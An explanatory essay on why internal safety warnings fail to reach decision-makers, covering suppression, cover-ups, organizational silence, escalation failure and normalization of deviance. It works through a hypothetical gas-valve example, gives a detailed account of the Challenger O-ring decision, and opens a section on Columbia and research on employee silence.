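# Deliberate suppression and organizational silence in the mishandling of internal risk findings

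## How a known danger can fail to reach the people who could act

An internal risk finding is a test result, incident, analysis or warning inside an organization that points to possible serious harm. Companies and public agencies that run hazardous technology routinely produce such findings, and many lead to a repair or a closer look. But sometimes nobody with the power to act does so, people die, and the finding turns up afterwards in a file. Investigators then have two broad explanations, that someone hid the evidence or that the people who could have acted on it never received it or didn't recognize the danger.

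That choice between explanations arose after the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, General Motors' 2014 recall of cars with a defective ignition switch, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. It has arisen again at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over what its directors knew of safety decisions in 2022 and 2023 and warnings that went unheeded before a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both explanations can be true of one case, since one person may conceal a result that ten others have misread. It therefore helps to follow a single finding and see where it can get lost.

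### Six steps from the test bench to the public

Someone produces a finding, interprets it, records it and passes it upward. Someone with authority then decides what to do about it, and the organization either discloses it or keeps it private. Suppose a company makes gas boilers, and its specification requires a safety valve to cut off the gas within two seconds of the flame going out. A test engineer chills forty valves to ten degrees below freezing and trips them, and one takes nine seconds, long enough for gas to collect.

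That result might never have existed. If whoever wrote the test plan assumed that boilers stand in heated kitchens, nobody would have tested the valves in the cold. Or a manager who suspected that the valves stick in the cold might have removed the cold trials from the plan to avoid finding out, which is a form of willful blindness (taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming a fact one believes is probably true).

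Once the nine seconds are on the screen, the engineer has to interpret them. The engineer may honestly blame the timer, or may think a slow valve is only a nuisance because only the installers know how many customers put the boiler in an unheated garage. An engineer who has checked the timer and writes "instrument error" anyway is concealing the result. The result can also be lost by mistake or on purpose when it is recorded. The engineer has to choose a category in the laboratory database and may pick "timing variance", where nobody searching for gas leaks will find the entry. Or the engineer may deliberately hide the result by retesting the valve until it passes and filing only the last run.

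People usually shorten a result when they pass it upward. A supervisor reduces sixty pages to one slide that reads "39 of 40 within specification", which is true but which nobody remembers the next day. A supervisor with a sales launch a month away might leave the failure off the slide on purpose. In a case between these two, an engineer says nothing because the last colleague to raise a problem lost a place on the project. The engineer knowingly withholds the result but would be relieved if somebody else found it.

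Even if the head of engineering reads the full result, it can go no further because of an honest but wrong estimate that no valve will ever get that cold, or because of an order to withhold it until after the launch. Finally, the compliance officer certifies to the regulator that the valves met the specification. The officer may have seen only the slide, or may have read the test report and signed anyway.

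Customers get the same boiler in every version of events, so a defect, an injury and an old document in a file are weak evidence of intent, however bad they look together. Telling the versions apart requires evidence of what particular people had read, how they understood it, and what they wrote to one another at the time.

### Five ways to lose a finding

Deliberate suppression happens when someone who understands what a finding shows withholds, alters or buries it so that others won't learn it. Neither engineer did this, because the one who honestly blamed the timer did not understand the result, and the frightened one did not want to keep anyone ignorant. People of any rank can suppress a finding, including a junior employee whose chief executive would have wanted to see it.

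A cover-up is deliberate suppression that an organization's leaders direct or knowingly approve. Newspapers apply the word to almost any bad news that comes out late. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a claim that leaders were involved needs its own evidence. A supervisor who doctors a slide to hide a result has suppressed it, but this is a cover-up only if the leaders ordered or knowingly approved it.

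Organizational silence can occur without anyone ordering it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) introduced the term in *Organizational silence* to describe a collective phenomenon in which powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to widely withhold information about potential problems. Employees keep their concerns to themselves because they think speaking up is useless or risky. Later writers name these two motives separately. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes "acquiescent" silence, in which people expect nothing to change, from "quiescent" or "defensive" silence, in which they fear the consequences for themselves.

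There is some evidence of how common silence is. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. It also reports its own interviews with working MBA students, 85 percent of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. These figures measure how people felt, not how many dangers went unreported, and an MBA class is not a cross-section of the workforce. *Reading the Wind* points out that an employee who rarely speaks may have nothing to report, whereas a silent one consciously withholds a concern. The engineer who blamed the timer made a mistake and was not withholding a concern.

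In a cover-up, people deliberately keep information from particular others, whereas organizational silence develops when many people each say nothing to protect themselves. Leaders may then be as surprised as anyone when the facts come out, though that does not clear them of responsibility. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists the managerial practices that research most often links to silence, including dismissive supervision, a lack of channels for reporting concerns, and promotion decisions that treat dissent as disloyalty.

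In an escalation failure, someone reports a finding, or at least writes it down, but it does not reach a person with the authority to act on it. Outsiders are quick to assume that staff kept quiet, so it is important to distinguish this failure from silence. Jones and Kelly objected to that assumption about healthcare staff in *Deafening silence* (2014). Several British public inquiries had noted that employees tried to raise concerns, often over a long period, and were ignored, yet the research literature still portrayed staff as too afraid to talk. Some researchers call this the "deaf effect", a slightly wider idea than escalation failure because it also covers bad decisions by executives who received a warning and dismissed it.

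An investigator can often tell escalation failure from silence by the emails, tickets and minutes it leaves, since silence leaves few records. Escalation failure can also cause silence, because routinely failing to act on the concerns employees raise is on the list of practices that lead to it.

Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of results outside the original safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the concept in a 1996 book on the decision to launch Challenger. Unlike an escalation failure, which stops a warning on its way up, normalization can still let the warning reach the people who could act, but they no longer recognize it as a warning. Suppose the boiler company accepts a valve that closes in 2.3 seconds, then the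 next year one that takes three, then one that takes five. Each time, the reviewers compare the new result with the last one they accepted, and nobody has yet been hurt. By the time the engineer reports nine seconds, the result no longer seems unusual to them.

Each acceptance in such a series can be proper on its own. Neil Armstrong, vice chairman of the commission on the Challenger accident, described NASA's formal procedure at a hearing printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1986). When a component did not meet its specification, NASA reviewed whether it was still adequate and, if so, granted a waiver that overruled the specification. Engineering would be hard to do without some such procedure. The danger comes from the accumulation of these acceptances, which any single review is likely to miss.

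All five patterns can occur in one company, even in the handling of a single valve. Schemes that classify whole organizations describe a general climate, so they cannot show what happened to a particular test result. *The case for change* summarizes one such scheme, by Ron Westrum, in which "pathological" organizations hide information, "bureaucratic" ones restrain it and "generative" ones value it.

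### Inside the organization and outside it

People can withhold a finding from colleagues, managers and directors, or from regulators, customers and the public, and either can happen without the other. Everyone at the boiler company, from the laboratory to the boardroom, might know about the slow valve while the regulator knows nothing. Internal reporting would then have worked, and the company would have concealed the finding only from outsiders. The reverse happens when the compliance officer, who has seen only the slide, certifies the valves in good faith. The regulator then receives a false statement that the officer believes, and the company's leaders may believe it too.

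A firm can keep a test result private without doing anything wrong. Firms publish few of their results, and much of what they withhold interests no one. Withholding a result can be wrongful when a law or contract requires a report, or when customers are relying on an assurance that people at the firm know to be false. Information can also reach outsiders without reaching the firm's senior managers. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew in part on records and information from numerous whistleblowers who had contacted the committee directly.

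### Five questions to ask of any case

1. Who held the finding? "The company knew" may mean that one technician knew, so the answer has to be a list of people and dates.
2. Did they see it as a danger? Someone can hold a document for years and misunderstand it throughout.
3. Did it reach someone with authority? Seniority is not enough. The person must have been able to stop the launch, order the recall or pay for the repair.
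4. Did anyone direct or choose its withholding? This separates suppression from accident, and a cover-up from the act of a lone employee.
5. Who ended up misled? The answer may be a regulator, a customer, a board of directors, or several of these at once.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, separates them by rating organizations on their capacity to recognize harm and their capacity to intervene against it. It calls the four resulting types functional, blind, paralyzed and incapable. The model concerns abusive leaders, and the paper offers it as a framework for future studies to test. But the distinction also applies well to the faulty valve, since a company whose engineers all understand the fault but cannot get anyone to stop production has a different problem from one where nobody understands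 it.

Blame depends mostly on the second and fourth answers. Most people judge an engineer who misread a timer far more leniently than one who falsified a log, even if the same family died as a result. Legal liability can depend on a similar distinction, since fraud generally requires knowledge and an intent to deceive, but negligence does not. A company can be liable for negligence even if every employee meant well, because the test is what they should have done. Directors also have their own duties concerning warnings that reach them or should reach them. The fifth answer affects who can bring a claim, and the company can be a victim rather than the culprit if one employee deceived all the others.

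A remedy can easily miss the cause of the problem. Dismissing a dishonest supervisor does not fix a database category that hides gas leaks from anyone searching for them. A confidential hotline may help where employees are afraid to speak, but it is close to useless where managers have left their reports unanswered for years. If the standard has become looser over time, better reporting only produces more results that everyone has learned to accept, and someone still has to judge the valve by the original two-second standard.

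### Who commissioned the four historical inquiries

On February 3, 1986, President Ronald Reagan created the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers. Reagan's order (Reagan Library, 1986) gave the commission 120 days to report and required federal agencies to supply the information it needed, as far as the law permitted, but did not give it subpoena power.

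On February 1, 2003, the day of the Columbia accident, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the board that investigated it. On February 18 he signed a new charter that the board's members had sought to make it more independent. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the board had its own staff, budget and records, could choose its own methods, and took witness statements in confidence and not under oath.

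Insurance Journal (2014) reported that General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board of directors retained Anton Valukas, chairman of the company's outside law firm, Jenner & Block. They made the request in March 2014. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that he had "unfettered access" to witnesses and documents. That access depended on the company's consent, since a private law firm has no subpoena power.

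The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure opened its own investigation of the 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second crash, under its chair, Peter DeFazio, and the aviation subcommittee's chair, Rick Larsen. Congressional committees can hold hearings, take depositions and issue subpoenas (Congressional Research Service, 2026). HeraldNet's *House leaders want to talk to employees who worked on 737 MAX* reported that the committee requested interviews with Boeing employees as a courtesy, without a subpoena.

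These arrangements affect how reliable each inquiry is, especially on whether anyone chose to withhold a finding. Rogers told senators that the Challenger commission would have to "rely in large measure on data collected by NASA". Senator Ernest Hollings, who had served on presidential commissions, replied that such bodies usually see what the agency brings them, and urged Rogers to send investigators to eat lunch with the launch crews. The commission did move from overseeing NASA's investigation to conducting its own, and its members and staff interviewed more than 160 people.

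The Columbia Accident Investigation Board promised witnesses confidentiality because people who have made mistakes, or know of others' negligence, often fear dismissal or prosecution. Candid witnesses help investigators learn how a message got lost, but outsiders cannot check their confidential statements. The board left any accounting of personal responsibility to NASA's administration and Congress, and pledged to alert both if it found evidence of crime or willful negligence.

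Valukas had the most material, with more than 230 witnesses and 41 million documents, and checked what employees said against the written record. But the report was a privileged one, written by the company's own lawyers for its board, and Valukas left it to government officials, judges and juries to decide whether witnesses were credible and whether anyone was civilly or criminally culpable. Huddleston (2014), in *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle*, relayed press reports that the directors had hired a second firm to examine how the company shared information internally.

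The House committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. It was the only one of the four inquiries with an openly partisan author. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the final report, and WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the committee's Republicans did not endorse it.

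## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch because cold might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Both organizations had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged those seals in flight, and NASA had launched 22 more shuttles in the meantime.

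Investigators therefore had to explain why people who had the evidence kept flying the shuttle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found flawed decisions and managers who kept serious problems to themselves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the case for about ten years, concluded that those managers had sincerely come to think the O-ring damage was acceptable.

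### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a tongue (the tang) on the rim of one fitted into a groove (the clevis) on the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap, and putty on the inner side kept the flame off the rubber. The designers intended the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap within a fraction of a second, and the secondary ring behind it to seal the joint if the primary failed. Workers assembled these "field joints" at the launch site, while a separate joint with its own rings connected the nozzle. The commission concluded that the field joint between the two lower segments of the right booster failed, and that no other part of the shuttle contributed.

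The original standard allowed no damage to the O-rings, since neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch them. In a 1977 test, well before the first flight, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but the tang and clevis bent apart, reducing the compression on the O-rings. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems and scheduled no tests to check.

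Leon Ray was an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. In 1977 he wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos that a superior signed and sent to higher management in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

### How each acceptance became the next baseline

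Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a five-step cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years: a signal of danger appears, someone officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Each time, the damage was "redefined as an acceptable risk" (Vaughan, quoted in University of Chicago Press, *The Normalization of Deviance*). When the shuttle returned safely, people expected that much damage on the next flight.

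The first warning came from the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion found in a field joint on any recovered booster. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system or raise it at the top-level review before the next flight. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and began testing how workers applied it. The field joints recovered from the next seven flights were undamaged, which made the problem look solved.

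NASA and Thiokol went through all five steps between February and April 1984, after O-rings in both a field joint and a nozzle joint eroded on one flight. Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Marshall's staff recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and the top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In practice, the acceptable depth of erosion had gone from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about five percent.

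Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded O-ring would seal. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, told Marshall that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the joint on the older Titan rocket, which Thiokol had used as its model. In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan the following month but did not deliver its final response until August 1985.

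In January 1985 NASA launched a shuttle with its booster seals at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas blew past the primary O-rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, said the grease between the rings was black "just like coal". Thiokol told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might leak too, but still concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

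Thiokol also described the weather before that launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan calls such a warning a weak signal. Other signals were mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Eventually the damage became routine, with some found in a booster joint on eight of the nine flights in 1985, and people came to see it as normal for the machine.

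The flight of April 29, 1985 was harder to reconcile with this view. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, when Thiokol's latest analysis had predicted at most 0.070. The secondary ring also eroded, but it held. The commission later calculated that a prediction error of the same proportion in a field joint would mean 0.225 inches of erosion, most of the ring's thickness. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, blamed the leak test before launch, which used air at 100 pounds per square inch. At that pressure, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. Marshall raised the nozzle test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, and shuttle flights continued.

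Yet Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the stronger test also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas reached the rings. Nozzle damage had occurred on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. When a commissioner asked Mulloy whether he had responded to worse-than-expected erosion by deciding that it was tolerable, he said, "Yes, sir. That is correct." Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player feels safer because he "got away with it last time".

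### What the launch officials could not see

Damage on this scale didn't alarm anyone outside the booster project, which Vaughan attributes to structural secrecy, her term for the way division of labor, rules and summaries hide information without anyone intending it. NASA reviewed each launch in tiers. Contractors certified their hardware to project managers at Marshall and other centers (Level III). Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston (Level II), who reported to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight (Level I). Senior officials depended on the project teams for engineering analysis, so they learned of the damage together with the project's opinion that it was acceptable.

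Less detail about the joint reached the higher levels of review. Thiokol's analysis of the cold flight of January 1985 filled 18 pages at a Marshall review and listed temperature as a concern. For Level I, the project cut it to a single chart that called the damage an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the 1984 review. The chart omitted the concern about temperature and relied on the secondary ring, although NASA had decided in December 1982 that the secondary could not be counted on once the joint had rotated. Headquarters had waived its backup requirement for the joint in March 1983, but staff at Marshall and Thiokol kept labeling the joint "redundant" in problem reports until after the accident.

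NASA's formal means of stopping a launch weakened similarly. A launch constraint holds up flights over a serious problem until engineers fix it or show why it won't recur. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985, after learning of the nozzle ring that had never sealed, then waived it for each of the next six flights and, by his own account, for Challenger. When William Rogers, the chairman, asked what the constraint meant in practice, Mulloy answered that the project had to "address" the latest damage at each readiness review and check that it was "within our experience base". But every damaged flight enlarged that base, so the check became easier to pass.

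NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II. Marshall did not report the O-ring constraint, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of it or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, though its task force was still looking for a fix. Rogers asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why anyone would close the problem then. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Marshall's staff logged the request on December 18 and marked the problem closed on January 23. Mulloy called both entries errors and said they were why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review, although the top-level review took place on January 15, before the problem was marked closed.

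In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring Level III to report flight safety problems and trends upward. The safety director in Houston who proposed the change said it was meant to streamline the system. During 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly problem list to Houston, to an engineer in flight control.

Normalization explains better than structural secrecy why flights continued after the one full briefing that headquarters received, on August 19, 1985. At the briefing, managers from Thiokol and Marshall reviewed every known case of erosion. They warned that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical", but advised that it was safe to continue flying. The commission judged the history they presented detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Aldrich's office was not involved, but the officials who attended had the facts and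 let the flights continue.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch pad to drop into the low twenties overnight. That afternoon Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, called a meeting of engineers, who agreed that this was far colder than anything they had experience with. The commission used testimony to reconstruct what happened next. In a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's staff described their concern to Marshall. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought they wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions, and later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

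The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would move into the gap too slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack where a sponge was needed. By the time the primary ring leaked, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary to seal. Thiokol had some evidence for this from a 1985 test, in which its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

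Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran its booster programs, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

Managers at NASA challenged the reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak in the cold had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" at the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the established case for flying. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch and remarked that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. He later disputed the wording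 that others remembered, but not the substance of the remark.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group talked for about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another engineer, showed the managers photographs and a sketch of the joint, but gave up when no one would listen. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. Mason testified that they took comfort from tests in which a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed. Thiokol had no proof that it wasn't ready to launch. Lund told the commission that NASA usually demanded proof of safety, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

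At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked for any further comments, and nobody spoke. In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz. McDonald could see why they disputed the figure of 53°F, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. He told them he would not want to explain that decision to a board of inquiry.

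Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 p.m. to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the spent boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been settled. Lucas was not part of the launch decision chain and did not pass this on. The launch managers met at 9 a.m. and discussed ice on the pad. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. The temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine, and the commission listed the joint temperature as 31°F. Rogers later asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

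### The comparison nobody made

People on the call made the mistake of comparing only the flights on which the seals had been damaged. Counting field joints only, there were seven such flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures show no obvious pattern, and the damage at 75°F seems to be evidence against a link with cold. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

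If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.33 percent. There are 10,626 ways to pick four flights out of 24, and only 35 of them consist entirely of damaged flights.

The commission's flight-by-flight data allow some checks on that figure:

| Flights and joints counted | Damage at 63°F or below | Damage at 66°F or above | Chance if temperature were irrelevant |
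|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 0.33% |
| Same, without the flight whose boosters sank | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.40% |
| Field joints, only flights after the 200-pound leak test began | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1% |
| Any booster joint, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 9.4% |

All four cold flights came after Marshall had raised the leak-test pressure on field joints to 200 pounds in early 1984, so the holes in the putty might have caused what looks like an effect of cold. Even among flights with the stronger test, though, the split is very unlikely to be chance. Nozzle joints eroded in all weathers, so anyone who pooled them with the field joints would have seen only a weak link to temperature, as the last row shows. The dividing line of about 65°F also comes from looking at the results, which makes the evidence in all four figures look stronger than it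 is. None of the figures is the probability of losing a shuttle at 31°F, which was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, but they would have been a good reason to wait.

The comparison required no new data. Wiley Bunn, who headed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the commission that the worsening record of the joints "just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembles it. Bunn's office was responsible for spotting trends, but NASA had reduced its staff, and it reported to the same directorate that developed the hardware. The tracking system followed problems one at a time, so it omitted the flights with clean seals, which were the ones that made the comparison informative. Nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the teleconference. The engineers who suspected the cold had treated it as a question about rubber, to be settled by bench tests, and Boisjoly said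 they had been trying to get more of that data since October. On the day of the teleconference, they had about six hours to prepare their charts and wrote some by hand.

### Did the managers know?

The commission criticized "a propensity of management at Marshall to contain potentially serious problems", and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". But it did not find a cover-up. It wrote that Moore, who was left with a false picture of the joints after a 1985 briefing, was "obviously misled" but not "intentionally deceived". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. Having known and should have known are very different accusations, and Vaughan's disagreement with the commission is largely about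 which one is correct.

Vaughan at first accepted the harsher explanation. In an interview with Columbia Magazine for its Winter 2025-26 issue, she recalled that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She changed her mind at the National Archives, while reading an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager who had pushed for the launch. She concluded that the commission had not understood how NASA's people made decisions because it had not understood the language they used. Mulloy's testimony about launch constraints illustrates her point. To Rogers, waiving a constraint six times sounded like ignoring an order to stop, but Mulloy was describing a scheduled item of business.

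The book argues that the launch was a mistake made by people who conformed to their organization's norms, not a gamble with lives they understood to be at risk. Much of the commission's evidence supports this. The commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to regard the erosion as a critical risk before the final readiness reviews. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying "under normal circumstances", meaning within past experience. The engineers' proposed limit of 53°F also supports the thesis, because it shows that by January 1986 the lowest launch temperature they would accept was that of the flight with the worst field-joint leak they had seen.

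Engineers at Thiokol understood the danger and wrote it down. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a failed field joint could mean "loss of human life". In October Ebeling opened a report on the struggling O-ring task force with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. Asked whether he had voiced that concern, Ebeling said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The Online Ethics Center notes that he did not confront management on the night of the call and said ten years later that he should have done more. Thiokol's engineers were sometimes silent, but they warned of the danger far more often. Vaughan never claimed that they kept quiet, so the warnings weaken her account less than they might seem to. They do show that acceptance of the risk was uneven. The people closest to the hardware were losing confidence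 in 1985, while their managers, who also knew that a leak could be catastrophic, still thought one very unlikely.

The pressure on Thiokol is harder for Vaughan's account to explain, though she does not deny it. Her chapter for NASA describes engineers on the call as "discouraged and intimidated by management response", and she attributes the pressure to a "culture of production", in which tight budgets and schedules had become part of everyone's idea of good work. But normalization is gradual, and Lund changed his answer in half an hour. Years of accepted erosion can explain why Mulloy was so confident, but they don't explain well why Lund, who had just recommended against launching, gave way after the customer objected. The commission's simpler account of Lund's reversal is more convincing.

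Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules also goes too far, since Marshall was required to report the launch constraint to Level II and didn't. Boisjoly and McDonald said that Thiokol sidelined them after they testified. Such treatment could discourage other engineers from speaking up, but it came after the accident and is weak evidence of what managers believed before it.

Vaughan criticizes the commission for blaming middle managers and saying little about the White House and Congress, whose budget decisions had left NASA short of money for its ambitions. She thinks this is partly why the agency's reforms did not prevent the loss of Columbia.

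The late call to Aldrich is the hardest conduct to classify. Mulloy and Reinartz discussed the recovery ships with him but chose not to mention a two-hour argument about the seals. This would be deliberate suppression only if they also understood what the warning meant and wanted to keep it from Aldrich. Mulloy testified that it was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved", and he had asked Kilminster for Thiokol's recommendation in writing and told Lucas about the dispute before the launch. On that evidence, the two managers' decision not to tell Aldrich was an escalation failure rather than deliberate suppression.

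## Organizational silence and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. NASA's engineers found the strike on film the next day. They and their colleagues asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers never obtained any.

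Thiokol's engineers had argued openly against launching Challenger and lost. The engineers who worried about Columbia also spoke up at first, but after what seemed to be a refusal, several of them shared their strongest doubts only with close colleagues or with no one. Management researchers had recently proposed a theory of why employees withhold their concerns.

### How a workforce learns to keep quiet

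In Morrison and Milliken's 2000 theory of organizational silence, some managers fear negative feedback, and some believe that employees mainly look after themselves or that management knows best. Such managers tend to keep decisions in their own hands, provide few ways to send criticism upward and react badly when it arrives. Employees notice this and discuss it. Newcomers hear what happened to the last person who complained, and soon share the general belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. People then stay silent, at first about one subject and later perhaps about many. Because their managers hear few complaints, they have little reason to change.

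As employees talk to one another, private caution becomes a shared belief, so someone can learn to fear a manager's reaction without having met the manager.

People also dislike delivering bad news in any organization. The psychologists Rosen and Tesser named this the "mum effect" in 1970. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews research suggesting that hierarchy strengthens the effect, because subordinates play down negative information when they report to a superior. They seem to do so most when they want a promotion or distrust the boss, though the findings on this conflict.

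Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, distinguish three kinds of silence by motive. Employees withhold information out of resignation in acquiescent silence, out of fear in defensive silence, and to protect a colleague or the organization in prosocial silence. Three engineers who say nothing in the same meeting may each have a different motive. Van Dyne and colleagues also argue that observers misjudge people's motives for silence more often than their motives for speaking. Accident investigators can make the same mistake, for example by taking resignation for indifference.

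### What employees say about their own silence

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four had at some time felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and only about half generally felt comfortable raising concerns at work. The issues included a colleague's or boss's poor performance, which 37.5 percent mentioned, and ethics or fairness, which 20 percent mentioned.

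When the researchers asked for reasons, 30 percent of the employees mentioned fear of being labeled something like "troublemaker", and 27.5 percent mentioned fear of damaging relationships. Another 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 percent feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. A fifth did not want to harm someone else, a motive close to prosocial silence. The researchers suggest that a bad label could lead to dismissal, because colleagues stop trusting a known complainer and then stop cooperating, until the complainer can no longer do the job well. They describe this argument as speculative.

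Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. This fits the idea that silence is a collective habit, although the only evidence of what the coworkers thought is each person's account. The 85 percent figure in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* probably comes from these same interviews, so it does not corroborate them.

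Employees may withhold even suggestions that would help their company. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, investigated why in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation and then a survey to test whether the results applied more widely. They found that people take certain rules about speaking up for granted. The blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five rules they identified:

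- The boss will identify with whatever you criticize.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes an observation that reluctance to speak may feel less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness". An employee who stays quiet for this reason may think of it as good manners, and might truthfully say in a survey that nobody is afraid to talk.

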